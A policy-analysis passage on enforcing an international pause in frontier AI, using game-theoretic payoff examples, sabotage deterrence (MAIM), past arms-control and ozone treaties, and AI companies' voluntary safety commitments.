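The choice of hardware affects w. If chips only report what they are doing, the rival can respond at once, so w stays fairly close to 0.5. If chips have built-in limits, the rival would respond more slowly, and a state that had evaded the limits could also refuse to sign the update that would free its rival's chips, so w might be much higher. Aarne and Petrie therefore conclude that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable.

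Aarne and Petrie give two reasons for caution about agreements that rely only on verification. First, these agreements leave large amounts of unrestricted computing power in place, so if one collapses, both sides can immediately turn to the dangerous methods it had prohibited. Second, a few hours of cheating might be enough to win, though they don't find this plausible at present. In that case retaliation would come too late, and built-in limits would be safer.

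Hardware that only verifies compliance does not punish a defector, so it deters defection only because the rival can respond by restarting development. Built-in limits on the chips are meant to prevent defection, but they weaken this threat because they also restrict the rival. Designers could have the chips unlock for both sides when inspectors confirm a violation, but then a false alarm could start a race.

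### Threats to disable a rival's project

A state might also stop a violation by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival on the way to superintelligence would disable the rival's project, first by covert sabotage and then, if necessary, by open attack. Each state would expect this from the other, so neither would try to build superintelligence. The name recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but the threat is to act before the rival succeeds rather than to retaliate afterwards.

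Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, separates the proposal's prediction from its recommendation. The prediction is that states will behave this way anyway, because each would fear domination by a rival with superintelligence. The recommendation is that they should make the arrangement more stable and use the time it gains to develop AI slowly.

#### What a failed attempt costs

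Sabotage mainly lowers the chance that a secret advance succeeds. Suppose it stops the project and both states go back to pausing. In the running example, development reduces the cheat's payoff by 0.8, compared with 0.2 for pausing, so it ends up with 1.9 instead of 2.5. If s is the chance that the rival detects the project and stops it in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 1.3s. The threat of sabotage therefore deters cheating only if s is at least 54 percent. The threat to restart required only 32 percent, because it leaves the cheat with 1.0 rather than 1.9.

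Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised this problem in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it has little to lose by cheating. If a cheat loses x when the attempt fails, the probability of failure, s, must be at least 0.7/(0.7 + x) to deter it. As x approaches zero, this threshold approaches 1, so failure must be almost certain.

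MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that sabotage could come close to that. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a model, and an attack would probably reach only part of the hardware. In the exercises its author had seen, which the author calls a limited sample, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but this slowed both without stopping either. *Against racing to AGI* adds that few cyberattacks have had a very large impact, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces, and that better algorithms would eventually make large data centres unnecessary.

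Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop the project. A rival that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would be a clear warning to other states. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a system of deterrence they can verify. The evidence that sabotage causes delay supports this more modest aim better than it supports permanent prevention.

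#### Knowing when to act

A threat also needs a trigger that the other side can recognise. The main candidate is fully autonomous AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors without people. MIRI objects that this trigger comes very late, that a state might reach it too quickly for a rival to respond, and that AI takes over research gradually, so there may never be an obvious moment to act. A model's abilities can also grow after training in ways that even its developers didn't foresee, and a foreign intelligence agency would know less than the developers.

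Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, but that would be a broader and more dangerous form of coercion.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from autonomous research to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. But everyone would notice a grid failure, while a state may not notice when its rival's research becomes fully autonomous. Talks about the line would therefore help only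 if the state could also observe that research.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect early acts of sabotage to show where the line is. In reply to Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they also say that MAIM would work even if nobody could tell who was responsible. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a developer that doesn't know who damaged its project, or takes the damage for an accident, won't learn where the line is.

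#### Whether anyone would carry it out

In the running example, a state that finds its rival cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting its own programme. If sabotage would either restore the joint pause or start a war worth 0, it is the better choice as long as the risk of war is below 60 percent. If sabotage that avoids war works only half the time, and the state restarts its programme when it fails, the limit falls to about 43 percent. These limits are high because the alternative, a two-sided race, already carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. They make the threat of sabotage believable, but also show how much risk of war a frightened government might accept.

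That government might be mistaken about what its rival is doing. *Against racing to AGI* gives the example of a state that wrongly believes a particular data centre is training the most advanced system yet and fires missiles at it. As projects become harder to sabotage covertly, military force may be the only option. MIRI also fears that if the threat to destroy the project isn't enough, states will have to threaten wider punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

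Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, not from their proposal, which would replace unplanned attacks with gradual steps and regular communication. Katzke and Futerman, who favour cooperation, agree that racing invites attack. They think a racing state could avoid a significant risk of war only if its adversaries didn't understand what superintelligence would mean, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race themselves. But the danger of racing doesn't make threats safe. *Against racing to AGI* leaves open whether deterrence or a race carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation.

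Delaney gives rough odds for the prediction, with the United States as the leader and China as the attacker. He estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If China did expect this, he sees a 60 percent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The estimates are one analyst's judgments, and he treats them as largely independent, although he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back.

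Deterrence of this kind also depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Delaney says a supporter of MAIM might recommend building data centres far from cities and not adopting the strongest cybersecurity. This weaker security would also let thieves copy the most capable models.

MIRI prefers to draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. States could monitor both more easily, and an attack would be more likely to prevent the dangerous work than to interrupt it. An earlier line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. It would also make deterrence similar to the agreements that inspectors could check, with force as the penalty for breaking them.

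### How the mechanisms compare

The judgments in the table about whether each party would act are rough, because the United States and China have not tested any of these mechanisms as penalties for breaking an AI agreement.

| Mechanism | Effect on payoffs | Who acts | Would they? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming the race | The cheat falls from T to P | The state that complied | Yes, if racing is better for it than waiting | Mutual defection stays an equilibrium, and the response may come too late |
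| Sanctions | Lower T, and P if other countries punish both racers | The state that complied and its allies | The state probably would, but its allies might not | They work slowly, and a winner can ignore them |
| Cutting off chips | Lowers T by slowing the secret programme | Countries in the chip supply chain | Probably, though exporters lose sales | The cheat has stockpiled chips or already faces the controls |
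| Benefits that stop | Raise R, and S too for a state that complies alone | Whoever provides them | Usually, because withholding is cheap | The benefit strengthens the cheat or is worth less than winning |
| Joint control of chips | Makes T harder to reach | Governments or a neutral party that sign licences | Yes, if they are independent of the cheat | A signatory licenses itself or shuts down its rival |
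| Limits built into chips | Make T harder to reach | The chips, under rules that members have signed | Automatic while the limits work | One side gets around the limits while the other remains bound |
| Threatened sabotage | Lowers the chance of reaching T and adds a risk of war | The rival's intelligence agencies and armed forces | Uncertain, and more likely if the rival fears domination | Late detection, mere delay or escalation |

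## What happened when rivals promised restraint before?

Nobody has yet tried to penalise a state for breaking an AI agreement, so the best evidence comes from promises of restraint in other fields. Scholars disagree about how to interpret it. In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states keep most of their treaty obligations most of the time, with little threat of punishment, because they usually sign only treaties that suit them. When states do break a treaty, it is often because the wording is unclear, the government lacks the money or control to comply, or the changes take time. Sanctions are costly and governments rarely impose them, so Chayes and Chayes preferred openness, practical help and ways to settle disputes.

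In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance with treaties was high, but argued that most treaties require little more than their members would have done anyway. The "depth" of a treaty is how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise do. A deeper treaty usually gives each member more to gain by cheating, so it needs heavier punishment.

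In the running example, a full pause is worth 1.5 more to each state than a race, but with a 32 percent chance of timely detection, a fine must be about 2.2 to make complying the better choice whatever the rival does. If an agreement covers only a tenth of the activity, and the gain and the temptation to cheat shrink in proportion, a fine of about 0.22 is enough, and embarrassment alone might be a large enough penalty. Both states could comply fully, but each would gain only 0.15 over a race.

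A high rate of compliance is therefore weak evidence about an AI pause unless the treaties were also deep. This section examines four cases, and in three of them the main rivals were the United States and the Soviet Union or, later, Russia.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, written for the US government, proposed that an international authority run every dangerous stage of atomic production, from uranium mining onwards. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations, kept most of this but added penalties. According to OSTI's *International Control*, part of a US Department of Energy history, the earlier plan had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. In his speech, available in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch called for "immediate,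 swift, and sure punishment" that no state could veto.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on atomic weapons. The two sides then argued about the order of steps. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the United States would have reduced its stock in stages, each after the matching controls were in place, whereas the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In December, a UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan never took effect because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts.

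Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before it could check whether anyone else was building them.

In the running example, a state that holds back alone gets 0.6 instead of the 1.0 it would get in a race. If the states could split their concessions into ten equal steps, and the losses shrank in proportion, whoever moved first would risk only 0.04 at a time. Some concessions can't be split that way. A state that has shown inspectors where its secret sites are cannot take the information back, and a rival with even a few bombs left is still dangerous.

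The dispute over the veto was about who would judge violations. A veto would have let the two states most likely to cheat block their own punishment, but without one the Soviet Union would have faced a majority that had just voted ten to none for the American proposals. Suppose a body detects half of all secret advances in time, and a state expects it to punish an innocent member with probability f. The fine needed to deter cheating is then 0.7/(0.5 − f). Once f is above about a third, the state would expect to lose more from mistaken fines than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. A government that thinks the judges are biased may therefore reject a penalty even if it intends to comply.

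The *Time* magazine article *Atomic Age* raised a different objection, that a state willing to commit a major violation would probably also refuse to accept punishment. Guaranteed punishment of a great power could have meant war.

No agreement was in force, so the Soviet Union violated nothing by continuing the bomb project it had already started. It tested a bomb in August 1949. American aircraft detected the radioactive debris within days, but by then the project had succeeded.

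As in that case, a country that is ahead in AI would be asking its rival to accept inspections while it kept its lead. The main difference is that the United States then had a monopoly on a finished weapon, whereas China already has capable AI companies and the American lead is a matter of months. That could make it easier to agree on equal terms. But both governments would be giving up commercial income as well as a weapon.

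### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Britain's draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text, according to researcher Milton Leitenberg's 2014 congressional testimony, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

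The Soviet Union decided to cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention before signing it, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its offensive programme at the end of 1971, and the programme violated the convention from the time it came into force in 1975. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind, and says it continued at least into the 1990s.

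The first strong public sign was a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk that killed more than 60 people. The spores had leaked from a military laboratory, though the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the organisation that ran much of the programme, provided more in 1992. The full extent emerged only after these defections (Chas, 2022).

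The delays give a rough idea of how often such evidence arrives without inspectors. If 14 years was a typical wait, the rate was about 0.006 findings a month, and the chance of a finding within a 12-month response window was about 7 percent. If the wait is instead counted from 1975 to the first American accusations over Sverdlovsk in 1980, the chance is about 18 percent. Both are below the 32 percent that Gan's example requires. One programme can't establish a rate, but it shows why it would be risky for an AI agreement to rely on defectors alone.

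Britain and the United States protested privately in 1990 about the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which violated the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. The convention stayed in force, but no one was penalised for the violation. Its members later tried to negotiate inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats and feared they would expose commercial and military secrets.

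The causes that Chayes and Chayes emphasised do not explain the Soviet violation, because the Soviet government understood the ban and had the means to comply. American compliance does not show that the convention restrained the United States. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the convention required little change in American policy.

Fear was a motive, alongside whatever advantage Soviet leaders expected from cheating. Alibek later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were still running a secret programme of their own. Without inspections, even an honest American renunciation could not reassure them. The same fear can lead players to defect in a Stag Hunt.

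Biological research is hard to check for much the same reasons as research on AI algorithms. But the United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, so it could discover the deception after 14 years and still be secure. A state that took that long to discover a secret AI project might not be secure.

### The INF Treaty, 1987–2019

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all land-based ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains. By May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

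Inspectors could check this on site. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the INF Treaty allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for five. The total was 185 over 13 years. The treaty also created a commission where the parties could discuss doubts about compliance. The right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, after which the parties relied on satellites and other intelligence, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

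The known violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty came after inspections had stopped. American officials later dated the first flight tests of a banned Russian cruise missile to about 2008. They raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it in July 2014. Russia denied the accusation and said that American MK-41 launchers broke the treaty. In July 2018, the NATO allies declared that Russia appeared to be in violation (NATO, 2019). The United States gave notice in February 2019, and its withdrawal took effect on 2 August (NTI, *US-Russia Arms Control in Peril*, 2019). About two weeks later, the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned.

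Detecting the violation took about five years, and the United States took another five to withdraw from the treaty after making its accusation public. Gan's game leaves out the second delay because both states accept every finding immediately. In reality, the United States had to protect its intelligence sources, persuade its allies and decide whether a broken treaty was still better than none. If an AI rival could gain a lasting lead in 12 months, a government that took five years to act would be too late, even if it detected the violation instantly.

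No violation on this scale came to light while inspections were running, and the treaty removed an entire class of weapons, so it would be wrong to conclude that inspection failed. But both sides kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither could have won a war by hiding a few missiles. The stakes in an AI pause might be higher, and inspectors would have to check computations as well as objects they could count.

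China was not a party to the treaty and had built many missiles of the type it banned. Russia had complained about that since the 2000s, and the Trump administration gave it as a second reason for leaving. A two-country AI agreement could come under the same pressure if a third country caught up, because the two rivals would then see less value in mutual restraint even if both had complied.

### The Montreal Protocol, 1987

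The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its first version required industrial countries to cut their use of CFCs by half, and later amendments phased them out. Governments report their own production and trade, while scientists independently measure the chemicals in the air.

The Montreal Protocol's drafters wanted to stop countries from staying out of the treaty and taking over the market for the chemicals it controlled. From 1 January 1990, UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-members. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) says such rules encourage countries to join and stop outsiders from benefiting from restraint they don't share. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the treaty.

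The trade ban was believable because it cost members little. They were already phasing out the chemicals, and keeping out cheap imports protected their own manufacturers of substitutes. A fund also paid developing countries for the costs of switching. Only countries that joined could get this money and access to members' markets.

How deep the protocol was is harder to judge. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States more than it cost, even if no other country made cuts, because it would prevent skin cancers. On those figures, the United States was in Harmony and needed no penalty. Poorer countries had more reason to stay out because they had less to gain from early cuts and more trouble paying for them. The fund and the trade rules probably mattered most for those countries.

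Two violations fit Chayes and Chayes better than the arms cases do. In 1995, Russia said it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. Other members treated this largely as a funding problem. They helped pay to close the factories and restricted Russia's exports in the meantime, and production ended in 2000. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

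Detection took about six years in the second case, but the ozone layer could recover from the delay, and the evidence came from air that no government controlled. A secret training run leaves no such trace, but the case is still relevant to AI because a government can sign an agreement in good faith and then fail to control its own companies. Helping the government find the companies that break the agreement may work better than punishing it.

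A trade ban on outsiders is harder to copy. The obvious AI equivalent is to sell advanced chips only to members, but China already faces American chip controls. Membership also doesn't prevent secret cheating. In Aldana's Prisoner's Dilemma example, state B's payoff is 3.4 from a race, calculated from the formulas, and 3.2 from the agreement, so it would sign if refusing lowered its payoff by more than 0.2. After signing, it would still get 9.0 if it alone cheated.

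In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) makes the same distinction, arguing that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. Trade restrictions might do this, but strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends separate, linked agreements for individual gases, so that each agreement can have suitable enforcement.

| Case | Promise | Checks | Who defected, or feared it | Time to detection | Outcome |
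|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | International control of atomic energy, then disarmament | Inspections by an international authority | Each side feared that the other would keep or build bombs | None, as the plan never took effect | No agreement, and a Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No biological weapons | None on site | The Soviet Union, from the start | About 5 years to strong suspicion, 14 to a key defector | Protests and an admission, but no penalty |
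| INF Treaty | No land-based missiles of intermediate range | On-site inspections until 2001, then intelligence | Russia, from about 2008 | About 5 years | Mutual accusations, then collapse in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol | Cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals | National reports and air measurements | Russia openly, and illegal producers in China | None for Russia, about 6 years for CFC-11 | Aid, export limits and a crackdown, and the protocol survived |

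### What the AI companies promised

Since 2023, rival AI companies have made several promises of restraint with no inspectorate to check them. That year, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments, including on testing models and protecting their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI at 83 percent and Apple at 13 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

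These figures measure disclosure, so a company that protected its weights well but kept quiet about it would score zero. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A high score can also mislead, because a company may have tested its models before it promised to. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of their commitments, which is the information needed to measure depth. The White House created no mechanism to monitor compliance.

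The promises at the Seoul summit of May 2024 went further. Twenty companies eventually agreed to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. By November 2025 eight of the twenty had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This was a poor result for the easiest part of the promise, since publishing a document takes little effort and anyone can check whether it was done.

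Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. A company that adopted the strongest existing commitment on each criterion would score 54 percent, so feasibility alone doesn't explain the low scores. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" when they discuss pausing.

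Some of these policies also tie a company's standards to those of its competitors. The third version of Google DeepMind's policy lets the company justify a deployment partly by how little it adds to the risk competitors have already caused. Such clauses resemble retaliation in a repeated game, since a company will not keep holding back alone. But they don't commit the company to restoring its standards once rivals improve theirs. One company lowering its standards can therefore lead others to do the same, a danger that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) also describes.

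Companies can rewrite these documents whenever they like. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. When the companies described their revisions, they did not clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes, or 30 percent by a more lenient standard. Changes that weakened a commitment were harder to find in those descriptions than changes that strengthened one. A Claude model did the first round of coding and Zhu, who designed the coding scheme, settled the doubtful cases, so the exact percentages need an independent check.

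#### A pledge to pause, and its removal

Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell short, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it removed that commitment. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with other companies' revisions because Anthropic published its reasons at length. In the terms of the game, Anthropic withdrew openly, so nobody had to detect the change.

An unconditional pledge to pause gives a rival with Prisoner's Dilemma preferences no reason to hold back, but a promise to pause *if others do* would give it one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. This new condition depends on Anthropic's own position, so it protects the company from falling behind but offers rivals nothing in return for their restraint.

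In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to persuade other developers to join in restraint. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. He committed Anthropic only to the first. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match that commitment. The evaluators are to have the same kind of permanent access as employees, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that they can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

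Altman's reply shows that one company's offer can prompt another's. It is weak evidence about restraint, though, because neither company has to slow down to keep this promise. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, has since reported on how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The bibliography of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists the report, dated 5 November.

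#### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the one-page accord is voluntary and that Trump called the approach "self-policing". The companies agreed to four layers of control: model monitoring, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

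The accord does not limit how capable a model may be, and no Chinese company signed it. Still, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would probably have to change something to carry it out. All three scored below the median on governance in the survey by Stelling and colleagues, which found that seven of twelve companies had no commitment to internal audit and only three described oversight by a risk committee of the board.

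On 3 December, officials met the signatories, by then listed as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will only "aim" to hold the first board review by the January date. Each company will hire its own auditor, and the accord sets no legal penalty for missing a deadline.

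Good internal controls would be valuable whatever rivals did. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. If a company with full access to its own systems took about two months to understand what it had seen, a foreign inspector could easily take longer.

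State law has begun to add penalties. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. A $1 million fine might embarrass a company but would hardly affect its decision whether to race. Because companies write the frameworks themselves, the threat of a fine also gives them a reason to promise less.

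### Which side of the dispute the record supports

Chayes and Chayes are most convincing when a government wants to comply but cannot yet, as with Russia's CFC factories. Their advice would also suit the AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in 2026, since neither side would gain much by hiding an incident.

In the two serious arms-control violations, by contrast, Soviet and Russian leaders knew what they had promised and chose to break it. More openness might have exposed the violations sooner, but the INF Treaty's commission and five years of public accusations did not persuade Russia to comply. The companies' record also fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument. Companies have readily made promises that do not slow them down, but Anthropic withdrew one that could have made it fall behind its rivals.

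The INF Treaty counts against the view that deep cooperation needs an outside enforcer. It lasted about twenty years before the known violation, with no court or fines to enforce it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom could answer that the threat of either side rebuilding its missiles enforced the treaty. They could also say that Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending anyway, which would make the treaty shallower than it looks. This second answer shows a weakness in their argument, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, and so a critic can call almost any successful treaty shallow after the fact.

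Compliance rates also leave out agreements that never came into force, much like the gap Fearon found in studies of negotiations. The Baruch Plan, for example, isn't counted. Had the Soviet Union accepted it, both the temptation to cheat and the punishment needed to prevent cheating would have been enormous. Governments tend to avoid signing the treaties that would most severely test Chayes and Chayes's argument, and a pause in frontier AI would be one of them. Both countries would have to give up something they badly want, and in the worst case the wronged country would have months to respond to a violation, where the United States took years.

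## Should resources go to the case where both sides see a Prisoner's Dilemma?

A pause in frontier AI would need stronger enforcement than most past treaties had. Building that enforcement would take money, researchers and political attention that could also go to diplomacy or to warning people about the risks. Aldana advised allocating resources "especially" to the danger of defection if both governments see a Prisoner's Dilemma. This advice can be read modestly or ambitiously.

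The recommendation to put resources into this case could mean only that an adviser who knows both sides see a Prisoner's Dilemma should work on verification and enforcement. It could also mean, more ambitiously, that the Prisoner's Dilemma deserves more resources than the other games, so an adviser who is unsure which game applies should prepare for that one first.

Aldana's essay supports only the modest reading. Its advice about enforcement is conditional, and its advice for a Stag Hunt is at least as strong. In a Stag Hunt, Aldana recommends putting "all efforts" into negotiating and persuading the rival of one's peaceful intent. Aldana never compares what the same money would achieve in each game.

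### Where enforcement makes the most difference

The best argument for the ambitious reading is that enforcement should make the largest difference in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where both states want an agreement that neither would keep on trust alone. In Deadlock, there is no agreement to enforce, and in a Stag Hunt, reassurance may be enough.

An invented example shows how far this argument goes. Suppose a fixed budget can pay either for enforcement work, including the verification it depends on, or for diplomacy. The budget raises the chance that the two states cooperate by these amounts:

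| | Deadlock | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enforcement** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Diplomacy** | 0 | 0.05 | 0.4 |

If an adviser puts the probabilities of the three games at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the expected gains are:

- Enforcement: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.26
- Diplomacy: 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.14

With probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, diplomacy scores higher than enforcement, 0.245 to 0.17. So even if enforcement does the most good in a Prisoner's Dilemma, it can be the wrong choice for someone who thinks that game is unlikely.

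To find the break-even point, let p be the probability of a Prisoner's Dilemma and h the probability of a Stag Hunt. Enforcement gains 0.45p more than diplomacy in the first game and 0.2h less in the second, so it is the better choice when

p/h > 0.2/0.45 = 4/9

The probability of Deadlock drops out of the comparison because neither kind of work helps there. If it stays at 0.3, the two kinds of work are equally valuable when the chance of a Prisoner's Dilemma is 21.5 percent and the chance of a Stag Hunt is 48.5 percent. Enforcement can be the better investment even when a Stag Hunt is twice as likely, because in this example diplomacy achieves almost nothing in a Prisoner's Dilemma, while enforcement achieves half as much as diplomacy in a Stag Hunt.

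The two governments' public statements give little reason to think that a Stag Hunt is more than twice as likely as a Prisoner's Dilemma. That favours enforcement here, but the result depends on the invented effects and assumes that the two programmes cost the same. With the first set of probabilities, diplomacy would achieve more per dollar if enforcement cost more than about 1.9 times as much.

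The best budget would probably fund both enforcement and talks. Suppose each effect grows with the square root of spending, so that a quarter of the budget produces half the effect of the whole budget, and the two effects add up. Enforcement should then get about 78 percent of the budget with the first set of probabilities and about a third with the second. This still understates how much the two depend on each other, because inspectors can't enter a data centre until diplomats have negotiated their access. The 0.5 for enforcement therefore assumes that somebody has already paid for talks.

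### Verification as a hedge

The example treats verification and penalties as one expense, but they are not equally useful outside a Prisoner's Dilemma. In every game Abraham and colleagues analysed, it helps if each country can credibly show the other that it is cooperating. Katzke and Futerman, who see a Stag Hunt, think verification could establish initial trust, which would grow as the states watched each other comply.

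In a Prisoner's Dilemma the states also need a penalty, but either can already threaten to restart its own programme. They lack a reliable way to discover a secret advance in time. Much of the new money needed even under the modest reading would therefore go to verification, which would still be useful if the game turned out to be a Stag Hunt. If the effect of enforcement work in a Stag Hunt were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the break-even probability of a Prisoner's Dilemma would fall from 21.5 to about 13 percent. If the effect were 0.4, diplomacy would never be the better choice.

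Verification may be worth paying for even in Deadlock, because it has uses besides supporting a treaty between rivals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that American export controls on advanced chips block harmless uses along with military ones. If the United States could check how buyers used the chips, its companies might sell more of them without undermining the controls' security aims. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper, says that slowing or steering AI development takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. A government that wanted only to enforce its own safety rules would also need much of that infrastructure.

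### Could persuasion be cheaper?

Katzke and Futerman consider a lack of political will a bigger barrier to an agreement than technology. If leaders came to believe that winning the race was too dangerous, they would be in a Stag Hunt, and much of the need for enforcement would disappear. Trying to change their minds need not cost much at first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which risks they see and which remedies look most promising. It predicts that beliefs will converge as the risks become more apparent, and that dialogue between the experts would speed this up.

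Barnett makes the related argument that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to act against a violator. If so, a campaign that changed leaders' minds would also make them willing to enforce an agreement. But they would still have to detect violations. Worry can also weaken the threat to restart development, as in Gan's model when a two-sided race looks dangerous enough.

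Persuasion can lower or raise the need for enforcement, depending on what the governments believed beforehand. Suppose the starting probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If a campaign moves 0.1 of probability from the Prisoner's Dilemma to the Stag Hunt, the gain from enforcement falls from 0.26 to 0.23, and the gain from diplomacy rises from 0.14 to 0.175. If the campaign instead moves 0.1 from Deadlock to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gain from enforcement rises from 0.26 to 0.31.

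A campaign also has to persuade both governments. If it has an independent 50 percent chance of persuading each one, it has only a 25 percent chance of persuading both. If it persuades only one, that government will still race when it expects its rival to.

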